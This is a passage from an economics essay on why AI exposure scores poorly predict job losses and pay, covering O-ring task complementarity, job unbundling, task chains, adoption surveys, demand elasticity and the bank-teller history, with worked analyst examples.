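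The weighted sum is right if tasks are separable, meaning that automating one task doesn't change the value of the others. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, considers this assumption almost certainly wrong for most jobs. For example, a restaurant can't use a cook who follows most of the steps in a recipe but skips the rest.

### When the qualities of tasks multiply

The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, describes production in which every step has to go right. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes Autor's 2015 version of the argument, which is that if every input is essential, raising productivity in some tasks "almost necessarily" makes the remaining ones more valuable.

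Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply Kremer's model to AI. A job has n tasks, and its output is the quality of each task multiplied together:

output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

As Imas sets out the model, a worker has h hours to divide among the tasks, and the quality of a task is a × the hours spent on it, where a is the worker's productivity. The worker does best by dividing the time equally, so each task has quality a × h / n. The firm can also rent a machine that does a task at a fixed quality θ. If the machine takes over k tasks, the worker spreads the same h hours over the other n − k, and output becomes

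θᵏ × (a × h / (n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The first part comes from the machine. The second part grows because the worker has more time for each remaining task, which Gans and Goldfarb call the "focus" mechanism.

An analyst might spend ten hours a week on each of four tasks: collecting the shops' figures, building the spreadsheet, writing the commentary and talking to the shop owners. Suppose the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it and equals 1 after ten hours. Output is the product of the four qualities, so it is also 1. If an AI system collects the figures at a quality of 0.8, a fifth worse than the analyst, the analyst has 13⅓ hours for each of the other tasks, which raises their quality to 1.33. Output is then 0.8 × 1.33³, or about 1.9. It would rise with any AI quality above 0.42.

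Suppose the analyst's weekly output was worth $2,000 before the AI, the AI costs $200 a week, and the analyst earns half of what is left after paying for it. The analyst's pay then rises from $1,000 to about $1,800. A quarter of the job would count as exposed in an exposure index, and someone who read the index as a forecast would expect firms to need a quarter less of the analyst's time.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that quality rises in proportion to time. An extra three hours with shop owners might well improve the forecast, but eventually there is nothing left to ask them. The table shows the same example when extra time improves quality less.

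| Effect of extra time on the remaining tasks | Output | Weekly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Quality rises in proportion to time | 1.90 | $1,800 |
| Quality rises with the square root of time | 1.23 | $1,130 |
| Quality doesn't change | 0.80 | $700 |

The weighted sum implies the last case, in which the extra ten hours are wasted and a firm that uses the AI could cut the analyst's week to 30 hours without losing anything. The sum and the O-ring model therefore disagree about how much better people do their remaining work when they have more time for it, which a researcher could measure.

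Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices "will overstate displacement when tasks are complements". This is true of jobs in which a person still has essential work to do and can use the time AI saves well.

### Evidence on bottlenecks

A scientific discovery takes many steps, and AI helps with only some of them. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and the UK about their use of AI. They reported saving nearly seven hours a week, and mostly put the time back into research. Nearly half said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu. AI sped up the quantitative and computational work, and the bottleneck moved to physical experiments and validation.

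Some of the saved time also went into a new task, checking AI output. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reports that nearly half of the scientists who saved time spent more than a quarter of it on these checks. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three quarters.

As in the O-ring model, the scientists used the free time for the rest of the job instead of working less. But the model also assumes that a worker's extra time improves the bottleneck, and a scientist who is waiting for a laboratory machine can't use extra time to speed it up. If equipment is the bottleneck, one would expect a growing backlog, and AI may raise the value of the equipment more than the value of the scientist.

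The survey can't show how much research AI has added. A laboratory with a longer list of hypotheses may test no more of them than before, but choose better ones. The scientists also estimated their own time savings, and METR's first trial with software developers showed how far off such estimates can be.

Records of AI use show the same unevenness. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. The scientists followed up on the AI's answer after about a third of requests, and more often when a request needed more expertise. Liao and colleagues note that faster work on some tasks may do little for science if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. Yet 98% of the scientists they surveyed expected AI to speed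 up discovery in their field. These scientists had all signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they were probably keener on AI than most scientists.

Chen and Stratton studied software firms where AI agents sped up coding but colleagues' reviews became the bottleneck. This evidence doesn't depend on anybody's opinion. An exposure score that rates coding as highly exposed would not reflect this bottleneck, because the delay occurs in a different task.

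### When AI reaches the last task

The O-ring model is reassuring for workers only while they have something essential left to do. The next table continues the analyst example, with quality rising in proportion to time.

| Tasks done by AI | Output if AI quality is 0.8 | Output if AI quality is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 2.37 |
| 2 | 2.56 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 2.05 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

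An AI with a quality of 1 matches the analyst's ordinary work on every task. But replacing the analyst altogether would cut output from 4 to 1, because the analyst can now spend the whole week on one task. Tests such as GDPval compare AI with an expert's ordinary work, so in this model an AI that ties with the expert makes the worker more valuable.

A better AI reverses this. If the firm still keeps half of what is left after paying for the AI, it would replace the analyst once AI quality reached about 2, because without the analyst it would keep all of it. If quality rises only with the square root of time, the firm would replace the analyst at about 1.16, when the AI is 16% better than the analyst's ordinary work. In both cases, the analyst's pay would peak just before the replacement.

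Growiec (2021) reached a similar result for whole economies in *Automation, Partial and Full*. Automating some steps of a complex task raises the demand for human work on the others, but automating every step lowers that demand. An exposure score that rises smoothly from 0.8 to 1 doesn't show that the effect on workers reverses somewhere in between.

Adoption can also be abrupt. In the right-hand column, automating the first task adds 1.37 to output and automating the second adds 1.63. If the AI costs the equivalent of 1.4 units of output per task, a firm would lose money by automating one task but make money by automating both. It would automate neither task at any price above 1.5 per task, and both at once when the price fell just below 1.5.

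Imas argues that firms have most to gain from automating jobs with few tasks. Suppose automating one task costs $10 million. If the workers have 19 other tasks, the firm still has to employ them, but if it is their only remaining task, the firm saves all their wages. Imas's main example is long-haul truck drivers, since most of their work is driving safely from one place to another. Their average exposure looks moderate, which understates their risk, because a single technology could remove the job. A management consultant has a higher score but is probably safer, because the job has at least seven or eight tasks that support one another.

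Averaging doesn't explain the whole contrast. The most widely used scores rate what language models can do, so they would miss self-driving trucks even if driving were one task among twenty. Jobs dominated by one task, like truck driving, also seem to be unusual. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, sorted O\*NET's tasks into 38 categories and used a language model to estimate how much time workers in each occupation spend on them. Workers spend more than half their time on a single category in only 2% of occupations. But that is a share of occupations, not of workers, and about three million Americans drive trucks for a living.

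### Weak and strong bundles

In the O-ring model, one person does whatever the AI doesn't. A firm could instead split the job and pay someone for only the part that is left. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that AI's effect on an occupation depends on how costly splitting the job is. In their model, a job has two tasks. AI can help with one of them while the same worker remains in charge of both, or it can do that task alone and leave a person with only the other.

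Three things make tasks costly to separate, according to Briefly's *AI threatens jobs that can be 'unbundled'*, which reports on the paper.

- Liability: one person has to answer for all the tasks. An engineer who signs off a bridge is responsible for the calculations as well as the design.
- Spillovers: doing one task makes the worker better at another. An analyst who collects the figures may notice that a shop sold nothing in March, and ask the owner why.
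- Shared context: every task requires the same background knowledge, which would take a long time to explain to someone else.

In a weak bundle, the costs of splitting up a job's tasks are low, so AI takes over some tasks and the job shrinks to the rest. Firms then need fewer workers if customers don't buy much more when the price falls. In a strong bundle, AI makes workers better at the job without replacing them, and the bundle protects both their jobs and their share of the revenue.

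Pay in a weak bundle can also fall when the number of jobs does not. Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), a summary of a talk, argues that if separating tasks becomes cheap, only "shells of jobs" remain, more people can do them, and workers lose the extra pay that their combination of skills earned. Garicano therefore considers unbundling a greater threat to workers than automation.

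In the talk, Garicano also describes an autonomy threshold, the level of ability at which AI can do a task without a person. Cruise control is below it and a self-driving car is above it. A ten-point rise in a model's test score could raise workers' pay if the model stays below the threshold, but could cut their pay if the model crosses it. The threshold is higher for messier jobs, so no single score marks it for every occupation.

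It is hard to tell weak bundles from strong ones in advance. If the only evidence that a bundle is strong is that the job survived, the theory can't predict which jobs will last. O\*NET lists tasks but not how hard they are to separate, and according to the talk's summary, there is a lack of good research on which bundles will survive. A bundle may be weak if clients already buy its tasks separately. The projects in the Remote Labor Index are already unbundled, because freelancers sold them as separate jobs, whereas GDPval's tasks come from inside people's jobs. A one-point gain on the Remote Labor Index may therefore be a better sign of lost work than a one-point gain on GDPval, even though scores on the Index are much lower.

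Bundles can also weaken. A change in the law could let a firm accept liability for an AI's work, and a system that records everything a worker knows about a client would make that context easier to share.

Spillovers between tasks can delay the gains from automation. In *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, automating the first few tasks in a closely related group adds little or nothing to output. Workers keep doing some of those tasks themselves because the practice makes them better at the tasks AI can't yet do. Automating the rest of the group adds more because workers no longer need the practice. An average that weights every task equally would overstate the effect of automating the early tasks and understate the effect of automating the later ones.

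### Chains of tasks

The order of the work matters too. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a job as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand or have AI do it and check the result. When AI does several steps in a row, the person checks only the last one. Demirer and colleagues call this a chain. If checking the last step takes time t, and the AI succeeds at the steps with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the expected time for the whole chain is

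t / (q₁ × q₂ × …)

because the AI has to start again until every step goes right.

Two hypothetical jobs each have ten steps, half of them exposed to AI. The exposed steps are adjacent in the first job and alternate with unexposed ones in the second. Every step takes ten minutes by hand. On an exposed step, asking the AI and checking its answer takes four minutes, and the AI succeeds 90% of the time. The step therefore takes about 4.4 minutes with AI, counting retries, which meets the 2023 rubric's test that AI halve the time. On an unexposed step, the AI succeeds only 10% of the time.

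In the first job, the AI can do all five exposed steps as a chain. It gets all five right 59% of the time, so the expected time is 4 / 0.59, or 6.8 minutes, compared with 50 minutes by hand. In the second job, an unexposed step follows each exposed one. Including an unexposed step in a chain would make the chain fail nine times out of ten, so the worker has to check the AI's output after each of the five exposed steps.

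| | Exposed steps adjacent | Exposed steps alternating |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure score | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Steps that AI does with no separate check | 4 | 0 |
| Worker's time (100 minutes without AI) | 57 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Fragmentation index | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The fragmentation index in the last row is Demirer and colleagues' measure of how scattered the exposed steps are. It is the number of separate pieces of work that a person still has to do or check, divided by the number of steps. The first job has five manual steps and one chain, so its index is 6/10, or 0.6. The gap between two such jobs can be even wider. In a four-step example from the paper, the firm uses no AI when the exposed steps alternate with the others, but gives half of the steps to AI when the exposed steps are adjacent.

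A chain can also include steps that AI does badly. In another of the paper's examples, three steps take 25, 6 and 8 units of time by hand, or 39 in total. The AI succeeds at the middle step only 30% of the time. If each step were done separately, AI wouldn't halve the time for any of them, so the job's exposure would be zero under the 2023 rubric. But a chain of all three takes 15.6 units, 60% less than by hand, because nobody has to check the first two steps.

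Both examples assume that a check at the end catches earlier mistakes, which is often doubtful. On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture of a bathroom, which hid the misshapen 3D model underneath. If a mistake in the first step doesn't show in the last one, the worker either checks more often, which breaks the chain, or accepts worse work.

Demirer and colleagues looked for chains in two kinds of data. O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so they had GPT-5-mini put each occupation's tasks into a likely sequence. They also used 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement, whose steps practitioners had already listed in order. Anthropic's records showed which O\*NET tasks people do with AI. Tasks done with AI came in runs of 1.45 consecutive tasks on average, longer than in randomly shuffled versions of the same data. Within similar occupations or kinds of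 work, a task was four to six percentage points more likely to be done with AI if a task right next to it was. This is a large difference, since people do only 13% of O\*NET tasks with AI. But neighbouring tasks are often alike, so some of the pattern may arise because AI suits both.

The result that matters most for exposure scores is mixed. Among business processes with the same share of exposed steps, AI did a smaller share of the work when those steps were more scattered. Demirer and colleagues found no detectable effect of scattering among O\*NET occupations. They think the real order of the work is easier to see in the business processes, which is plausible, but those processes cover less of the economy. Forecasters who use O\*NET can't yet correct an occupation's score for the order of its tasks.

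### When firms redraw jobs

Employers also decide which tasks belong to the same job, and they can change the grouping. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models jobs whose wages depend on their most expert task. Giving simple tasks to an expert wastes expensive time, but anyone else who takes them on has to work out what the expert has already done. In the model, firms divide tasks between jobs at the point where these costs balance.

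AI can split a job or widen the range of tasks it includes. A machine tends to split a job if it has standard interfaces that anyone can operate, and to widen it if it works only for someone who knows the context. AI can also regroup tasks without automating any of them, if it makes work easier to hand over.

An example from Demirer and colleagues illustrates how a small change in handover time can alter the way a firm divides work. Three tasks need skill levels of 3, 1 and 2, and take 1, 2 and 2 hours. Handing the work to another worker takes three hours after the first task and half an hour after the second. A worker's hourly wage equals the sum of the skill levels of their tasks. The cheapest arrangement is to give the first two tasks to one worker and the third to another, which costs 18, while three specialists would cost 18.5. If AI-written notes shortened the first handover by 12 minutes,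 three specialists would cost 17.9 and the firm would split the job. The exposure score would still be zero, because the AI hasn't done any of the three tasks.

Redrawing the boundaries of jobs also changes which skills earn money. An earlier version of Gans's paper notes that a skill that had no effect on the old wage can become the main part of the new one, while the skill the old wage depended on can stop affecting pay. A study that holds the job's boundaries fixed would miss this change.

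Junior workers are most at risk when their jobs consist of the tasks that are easiest to separate. Gans finds that a bundle of tasks can protect the top job while the less expert role disappears. For example, a firm might have a senior analyst, who visits the shop owners and answers for the forecasts, and two juniors, who collect figures and build spreadsheets. O\*NET would list all three under the same occupation, with an exposure score of about two thirds. If AI takes over the juniors' work, the senior analyst may earn more and both juniors may lose their jobs. The score would then be close to the share of jobs lost, but only because whole jobs were exposed rather than parts of each job. If the three analysts had shared all the tasks equally, the score would be the same, but the firm might have kept everyone.

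The firm may regret this later if building spreadsheets is how juniors learn to judge a forecast. It has little reason to pay for that practice itself, because a trained junior can leave for a competitor.

### Who gains and who loses within an occupation

Even when everyone in an occupation does the same tasks, people are good at different ones. Freund and Mann built a model in which workers choose the occupation that suits their skills and have to do all of its tasks. When AI takes over a task, workers spend that time on the remaining ones. Freund and Mann estimated people's skills from wages and job changes in the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979, a long-running US survey. For example, if someone has worked as a software engineer and as an economist, Freund and Mann can estimate how well they code from the first wage, and how well they write by comparing it with the second.

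An occupation's exposure score isn't enough to predict how AI will affect each worker. In a simplified example, two clerks split their time equally between processing records and serving customers, and their pay reflects their average skill. One has a skill of 12 at records and 8 with customers, and the other has the reverse, so both average 10 and earn the same. Both also have an exposure score of 0.5, because AI can do the records but not the customer service. When AI takes over the records, the first clerk's average falls to 8 and the second's rises to 12, so the first earns less and the second earns more.

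Freund and Mann used the 2023 task ratings to project the effects of language models. In their projection, workers in highly exposed office jobs who specialise in processing information leave for other occupations and lose pay, while those who are better with customers or at coordinating work stay and earn more. The largest gains go to people who move into these jobs after AI removes the tasks that had kept them out. Average pay in the most exposed occupations rises, but largely because different people do the work. The average therefore doesn't show that many of the original workers left and took a pay cut.

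That version of the model holds fixed the prices of what occupations produce. In Freund and Mann's 2026 version, the whole economy adjusts, and moderate exposure benefits workers on average while high exposure harms them. Pay for social skills rises and pay for analytical skills falls, and low earners gain more than high earners. A forecast that assumed losses rise in proportion to exposure would show a small loss for moderately exposed workers, who gain on average in the model.

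These are projections, not observed effects of AI on pay. They rely on ratings that nobody had tested against AI's actual work, and on the careers of people who were young in 1979 and may have different skills from today's clerks. They also assume that firms won't change which tasks each job combines, so splitting the clerk's job in two could change who gains.

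## From usable AI to the number of jobs and their pay

Even when AI could save a firm time, after allowing for checking and for the tasks it can't do, the firm still has to decide whether AI is worth the cost. If the price falls, customers decide how much more to buy. Pay depends partly on how many people can do the remaining work.

### Why firms leave usable AI unused

An exposure score describes what AI could do, but not how well or how cheaply people already do it. Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Exposure*, add that comparison. In their model, a firm uses AI for a task when it gets more for its money from the AI than from the worker:

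AI's output / cost of using the AI > worker's output / worker's wage

Suppose an AI-written commentary on a shop's sales costs the firm $25, including the software and the time to check it. An analyst who earns $40 an hour and writes one commentary an hour costs $40 per commentary, so the firm saves $15 by using the AI. A colleague who earns the same but writes two an hour costs only $20 per commentary, so the firm would lose $5 by using the AI, even though the task's exposure score is the same for both analysts.

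Lindenlaub and colleagues tested the idea on a representative survey of German employees. They estimated how productive workers are relative to their pay and converted exposure scores into estimates of AI's productivity. They then inferred the cost of using AI for each task from where workers had adopted it. The resulting index accounts for almost 60% of the variation in AI use between occupations, compared with 14% for exposure scores alone. The index and the exposure scores give substantially different results for about 30% of workers.

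The better fit is probably partly circular, because the costs come from data on adoption. If few people use AI for a task, the model will tend to assign AI a high cost there, whether the reason is the price, a privacy rule or a sceptical manager. The index is therefore better evidence about why people used AI at the time of the survey than about who will use the next AI model.

Bick and colleagues measured adoption of generative AI in the US with four rounds of a national survey between August 2025 and May 2026, which reached nearly 14,000 workers. They showed workers the ten most important activities in their occupation and asked which ones they did, and which they regularly did with generative AI. By May 2026, 45% of workers used it at work. Exposure scores explained some of the differences in adoption between occupations, but how much depended on the score.

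| Exposure score | Share of the variation in adoption between occupations that it explains |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's 2023 ratings, δ = 0 | 5% |
| GPT-4's 2023 ratings, δ = 0.5 | 40% |
| GPT-4's 2023 ratings, δ = 1 | 50% |
| Webb's patent score | 23% |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans' index | 53% |

The 2023 ratings predict adoption best when tasks that need extra software count in full. The British data from 2023 and 2024 suggested giving those tasks a weight (δ) of about a third, so the best value may have risen as firms built the software. But the two studies also used different raters and methods, which could explain the difference. Felten, Raj and Seamans' index predicts adoption slightly better still, although it describes the AI of 2020. It overlaps heavily with a simple measure of cognitive work, so it may do well mainly because people who work with information use chatbots. *Who Adopts AI?*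 (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) also found that exposure measures based on benchmarks predict adoption better than those based on patents or focused on language models.

The largest errors in predictions from the 2023 ratings include overestimates for clerical workers and an underestimate for chief executives. The ratings implied that 54% of receptionists and information clerks would be using generative AI, but only 8% were. For bank tellers, the prediction was 52% and the result 18%, and for customer service representatives it was 61% and 30%. Among chief executives, 80% were using AI, compared with a predicted 52%. Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers face rules about confidential data, standardised procedures and weak incentives to experiment, while people with more autonomy can just start using AI. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) found something similar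 in Europe, where exposure translated into more AI use among workers who had more influence in their organisations.

Some of the surprises may be noise. Construction equipment operators were the most under-predicted occupation, with 61% using AI instead of the predicted 20%. But the comparison includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents, where the margin of error would be about 20 points either way.

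A survey of workers also can't count AI that has replaced workers, which is the kind of adoption that a forecast of job losses needs to include. If a company's chatbot answers customers without any employee involved, no employee reports using it. The 30% for customer service representatives therefore measures how many use AI as a helper, and it could stay the same while firms automated much of the work.

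Adoption also varies greatly among people with the same job. In about 60% of occupations, fewer than half of workers use generative AI, and no activity has an adoption rate above 70%. A worker's occupation accounts for only about 18% of the differences in who uses AI, and exposure scores account for 8% or 9%. Workers who use AI tend to use it for many of their tasks, and those who started at least six months before the survey used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs. If experience is the cause, workers will use AI for more tasks even if the models don't improve, but early adopters may just be keener to use it.

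Records of chatbot use are a poor substitute for asking workers. Companies that classify conversations usually don't know the user's occupation, so they tend to assign the conversations to generic activities. According to Bick and colleagues, more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations fall under editing written materials, but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that activity. Most people edit as part of another task, such as preparing a report. The Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot records and the survey differ widely on which activities people use AI for, and no two of them have a correlation above 0.4. These problems weaken any index that uses such records to measure adoption, including Anthropic's observed exposure.

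### Demand and the number of jobs

If 70% of the analyst's work is like GDPval's tasks, GPT-5.5 would save about 40% of the time a forecast takes. If firms used it for half of all forecasts, the average forecast would take 20% less labour. The number of analysts they then need depends on how many more forecasts customers buy.

The calculation takes one line, which Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives. Let A be output per hour of work, w the hourly wage and p the price, which is w / A if wages are the only cost. Customers buy D(p), which is proportional to p to the power −ε, where ε is the demand elasticity. The amount of labour needed is then

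L = D(p) / A, which is proportional to A^(ε − 1)

If labour per forecast falls by 20%, A rises by a factor of 1.25, so employment changes by a factor of 1.25^(ε − 1). In the last column of the table, wages are no longer the only cost.

| Demand elasticity | Change in orders | Change in jobs | Change in jobs if wages are only half of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +12% | −11% | −16% |
| 1 | +25% | 0% | −11% |
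| 2 | +56% | +25% | −1% |

For the same saving in labour, the result ranges from a loss of one job in nine to a gain of one in four.

The third column depends on strong assumptions. Firms must compete hard enough to pass the whole saving on to customers, and wages, incomes and the price of the AI must not affect the result. The elasticity must also stay the same as the price to customers falls, and each worker must keep working the same hours.

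The effect on jobs depends heavily on how much of the price is wages. If wages make up half of the price, a 20% saving on labour cuts the price by only 10%. The firm would then need slightly fewer analysts even with an elasticity of 2, and employment would rise only if the elasticity exceeded about 2.1. The common rule that jobs grow if the elasticity is above 1 therefore applies only when wages are nearly all of the cost. It is least useful for an analyst employed by a supermarket. Cheaper sales forecasts hardly change the price of groceries, so any extra demand would have to come from managers who want more forecasts.

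Historical evidence gives little support for a constant elasticity either. The US textile and steel industries both added jobs for decades while productivity grew rapidly, then lost most of them. In the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold and consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed more than three times as much labour. But Bessen notes that the number of production workers making woven cotton and synthetic cloth fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, and that the number in steel fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. Trade explains some of the losses, especially since the mid-1990s, but he attributes most of them to technology and changes in demand.

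Bessen argues that people buy a product for its most valuable uses first. When cloth was expensive, a lower price let people buy clothes they couldn't afford before, and sales grew faster than the price fell. Once people had enough clothes and curtains, a further fall in price sold little extra cloth, and each gain in productivity reduced employment. The price elasticity of demand starts above 1 and ends below it, so employment rises and then falls.

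The same could happen to sales forecasts. A shop that pays for one forecast a year might want one every month if the price fell, but it would have little use for one every hour. Predicting the effect on jobs would require knowing how much unmet demand there is, and for most services that AI could make cheaper, nobody has measured it. An elasticity of demand estimated from small price changes in the past may also be wrong for a large fall.

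### Bank tellers and cash machines

Bank tellers are the best-known case of automation that didn't eliminate an occupation. A commentary in Fortune (2026) uses them to put fears about AI in perspective. US banks began installing cash machines around 1970 and had about 400,000 by 2010. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2016), the number of tellers rose from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, although their share of all US jobs fell.

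*Tellers, toil and technology* (Bessen, 2015) describes how cash machines let banks run an average urban branch with 13 tellers in 2004, down from 20 in 1988. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. The tellers' remaining work also became more valuable, because tellers who knew their customers could sell them loans and other services.

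By these figures, demand made up for most of the labour saved in urban branches. With 35% fewer tellers per branch, banks needed 54% more branches to keep the same number of tellers, and 43% more would have left them with about 7% fewer tellers. Nationwide, the number of tellers held up over a longer period.

Cheaper branches were only one reason for the growth. The Conversable Economist (2015), an economics blog, points out that many states relaxed their limits on new branches in the 1980s and 1990s. Even if cash machines hadn't existed, banks might have opened many of these branches, and then employed more tellers in each. The case shows that an occupation can survive the automation of its most common tasks, but it can't show how much of the rise in demand came from lower costs.

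Teller jobs eventually disappeared in large numbers. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that employment has fallen by nearly 30% since 2010 and that job postings are down by almost two thirds. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* profile lists 339,200 jobs in 2025 and projects a further 13% fall by 2035. The Bureau expects people to visit branches less as they deposit cheques by phone and bank online more. It also expects newer cash machines, some with video links to a teller elsewhere, to reduce the number of tellers in each branch.

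An exposure score for bank tellers in 1980 would have been high because a machine could hand out cash and take deposits, but anyone who read it as a prediction of job losses would have been wrong for 30 years. A later score based on the tasks at the counter could have missed the effect of mobile banking, which didn't do the teller's work any better but meant many customers no longer needed to come in. A score that rates AI on a job's current tasks can miss similar changes. For example, shop owners might stop ordering forecasts because their till software includes one.

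### Jobs with low scores and high risk

Scores can also miss a threat from a different technology. Imas extends the argument about truck drivers to warehouse workers, and thinks both may be at more risk than consultants despite their lower exposure scores. In Bick and colleagues' survey, none of the workers who drive vehicles to or at work sites used generative AI for the driving. This is to be expected of a chatbot, and it isn't evidence about whether a self-driving system can do the job.

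Much warehouse work consists of a few related tasks, such as picking, packing, sorting and moving pallets, so a firm that automates all of them saves the worker's whole wage. Firms tend to automate more when labour becomes more expensive. Some firms abroad already run "dark warehouses" around the clock with very few people. Aurora Innovation and Kodiak Robotics run driverless trucks in pilots and on a few commercial routes.

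Rising demand can't protect these workers as it protected tellers. Bessen's formula applies to technology that lets each worker produce more, so extra orders still require extra labour. If a truck needs no driver, cheaper transport may double the amount of freight without creating any driving jobs on those routes. The extra jobs would go to others, such as mechanics and loaders.

Because consultants would still have essential tasks to do, their pay and employment may both rise if cheaper and better advice brings in more clients. But the same high exposure to AI could reduce employment if clients want no more advice than before.

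Imas's prediction depends on self-driving trucks becoming reliable on long routes. It applies to jobs with few essential tasks where a machine is close to doing all of them, and doesn't show that low-scoring jobs are riskier in general. Roofers and nurses have several tasks that no machine can do, and a plumber's low score may be an accurate sign of safety. To find the jobs the prediction applies to, a forecaster has to look at robots and vehicles as well as language models.

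### Which part of the job AI takes

In 1980, accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a lot of routine work that computers could take over, such as reconciling bank statements or compiling inventories. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, show that the two occupations then moved in opposite directions. The table gives US figures, with pay adjusted for inflation.

| Occupation | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
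|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson explain the difference by the tasks that remained in each job. Computers took over accounting clerks' simpler bookkeeping, leaving them the problems that require training. Fewer people were qualified for the remaining work, so pay rose and employment fell. Inventory clerks lost their more demanding tasks, such as computing prices, and were left with counting, stocking and weighing. Many more people could do that work, so employment grew and pay fell.

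The explanation assumes that each worker has to do all of an occupation's remaining tasks, and that experts can do simple tasks but beginners can't do expert ones. If a firm could split the job, as in Garicano and colleagues' weak bundles, it might give the simple tasks to someone else, and the pattern could change.

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations. To avoid relying on their own opinion of each job, they measured expertise by the vocabulary of the task descriptions, on the theory that experts use words that are rare in general and common only within a particular field. "Makes beds" scores very low, while a mechanic's task of reinstalling plumbing, electrical and rigging connections scores high. They then compared official task lists from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks each occupation had lost or gained.

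Occupations that lost simple tasks or gained expert ones tended to pay more, relative to others, but those that became more expert also tended to lose jobs. Separately, employment tended to rise or fall with an occupation's total number of tasks. An exposure score resembles that total because it measures how much of a job AI could affect, but not whether the expert or the simple part would remain.

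Proofreaders and taxi drivers are two of the clearest examples in Autor and Thompson's slides. Proofreaders no longer have to place a proof and the original side by side on a reading board. Between 1980 and 2018, their number fell by about 60%, and their pay grew faster than average. Taxi drivers in most of the country no longer need to know the streets. Over the same period, the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs more than tripled, and their pay grew more slowly than average.

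However, changes in expertise are a weak guide to what happens in any single occupation. According to the slides, they explain about 4% of the variation in pay growth and 2% of the variation in employment growth. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen for another reason. Their model assumes that demand for each occupation's work is elastic, but firms may have had all the bookkeeping they needed. The fall would then be an example of Bessen's satisfied demand instead of a shortage of qualified people, though the rise in pay fits Autor and Thompson's explanation better.

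If the pattern holds for AI, a high GDPval score may point to lower pay more than to fewer jobs. GDPval's tasks come from experienced professionals, so the test mainly measures whether AI can do the expert part of a job. If AI took over that part and people still had to do the rest, more people could enter the occupation and compete for its work. But GDPval doesn't test the phone calls and meetings that would be left, and these may require as much expertise as the documents it does test. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* (2025) reports Autor's caution that the data end in 2018 and can't fully predict the effects of AI.

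AI can also change how hard a task is without removing it. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) distinguish between AI that makes tasks faster, simplifies them or automates them. If AI helps a beginner write a good sales commentary, the task stays on the analyst's list but requires less expertise. Comparing old and new task lists would show little change, as would an exposure score based only on whether AI halves the time the task takes.

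### The economy as a whole

Economists also use exposure to predict how much AI will add to total factor productivity, which is the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital. Acemoglu, and separately Aghion and Bunel, published forecasts in 2024. As the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows, both use the same formula:

productivity gain = share of GDP in exposed tasks × share of those tasks that is profitable to automate × average cost saving × labour's share of the value produced

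With Acemoglu's inputs, the gain over ten years is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535, or about 0.66%. With Aghion and Bunel's, it is 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57, or about 6.8%, which is about ten times as much. The last column of the table shows what Acemoglu's forecast would be if he replaced only the input in that row with Aghion and Bunel's.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's forecast with only this input changed |
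|---|---|---|---|
| GDP share of exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share, adjusted for exposure | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| Gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | |

The first two inputs account for most of the disagreement. Together they imply that AI will take over tasks worth 4.6% of GDP in Acemoglu's forecast and 30% in Aghion and Bunel's. The first input is an exposure estimate, which is uncertain because it depends on the raters and on guesses about software that doesn't exist yet. The second is a forecast of adoption. Bick and colleagues' survey implies that about 20% of the workers who do an average task use generative AI for it, which looks closer to Acemoglu's 23% than to Aghion and Bunel's figure. But the survey figure includes tasks with no exposure and covers only the first few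 years of adoption, and using AI for a task isn't the same as automating it.

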